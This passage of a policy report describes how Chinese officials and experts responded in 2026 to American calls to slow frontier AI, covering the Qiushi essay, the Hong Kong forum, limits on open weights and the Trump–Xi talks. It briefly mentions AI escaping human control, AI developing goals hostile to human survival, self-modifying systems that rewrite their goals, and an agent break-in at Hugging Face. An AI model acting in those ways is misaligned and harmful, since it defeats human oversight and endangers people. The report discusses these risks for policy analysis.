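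### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Xi gave a rare speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, and several specialists discussed it in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She was not convinced that China's leaders meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to reliance on domestic technology.

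Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant, low-priority concern when Chinese models lagged, and gradually began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. Tang's reported remark sounds much like the older official view. If Lu is right, China's position could change again as its models improve, though she was unsure whether officials would act on their new language.

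The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 16 November. According to its essay, AI could, in an "intelligence explosion", develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The phrase means a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI improves itself, although jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing AI development, and it may express the journal's own view without signalling a change of policy.

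Senior Chinese experts explicitly rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, responding to essays that Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and wanted the law to require developers to report serious incidents.

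Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. The two men disagree about AI progress as a whole but are closer on AI that changes itself. A rule on such AI could directly affect Zhipu's self-training system, although the system probably falls outside Gao's exception for now because people still set its goals.

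Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. That would make any rule based on a model's abilities hard to enforce. Chinese experts do not all agree with Gao. Zhang Hongjiang, for example, wanted developers to put more effort into safety than into capability.

### The reported limits on open models

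Beijing may restrict the publication of Chinese models before it restricts their development. According to Reuters, officials were considering limits on foreign access in July. Arcesati could not tell whether they were worried about dangerous AI or about valuable technology leaking abroad.

Published weights cannot be kept inside China, so an effective limit would probably stop companies from publishing their best models, or make them wait. That would reduce the number of people abroad who could misuse the models, which is one of the main dangers Zhipu adds. But the limit wouldn't slow Zhipu's research, and might speed it up if foreign customers had to pay for access to a closed model.

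Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in his July speech. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thought he wanted to keep the influence China gains abroad from its free models, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights by early September, so any limit then in force did not prevent that release.

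### The Trump and Xi meetings

After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both is unclear. Gong said the governments still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi also called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military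 decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nothing the leaders announced limits how fast anyone may develop AI. A working incident mechanism would still be useful, because each side would learn about the other's accidents and could better judge how seriously the other takes them.

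### Whether restraint serves American companies

Global Times argued that the American executives wanted to protect their market position. The essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by listing its shares became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers, so the rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had cited Tang as evidence of common ground on safety, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

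Some Americans share these suspicions. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself.

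Amodei's warning could benefit Anthropic and still be true. The break-in at Hugging Face happened, and Anthropic's share listing has no bearing on whether a more capable group of agents could do worse. Amodei's first step would also put outsiders inside Anthropic, where they could report its failures. Anthropic had not slowed its own work when Global Times criticised it, but *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has since delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two Amodei wants, but the delay makes it harder to argue that his warning was only marketing.

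The Chinese objection is stronger when it concerns the terms of a slowdown. If both countries worked at half speed, the three-month American lead in the example above would become six months, and export controls would make it longer. Governments could instead set a ceiling on what any model may do and let developers that are behind catch up. Beijing would probably find that easier to accept, but American companies would lose the lead that Amodei wants to keep.
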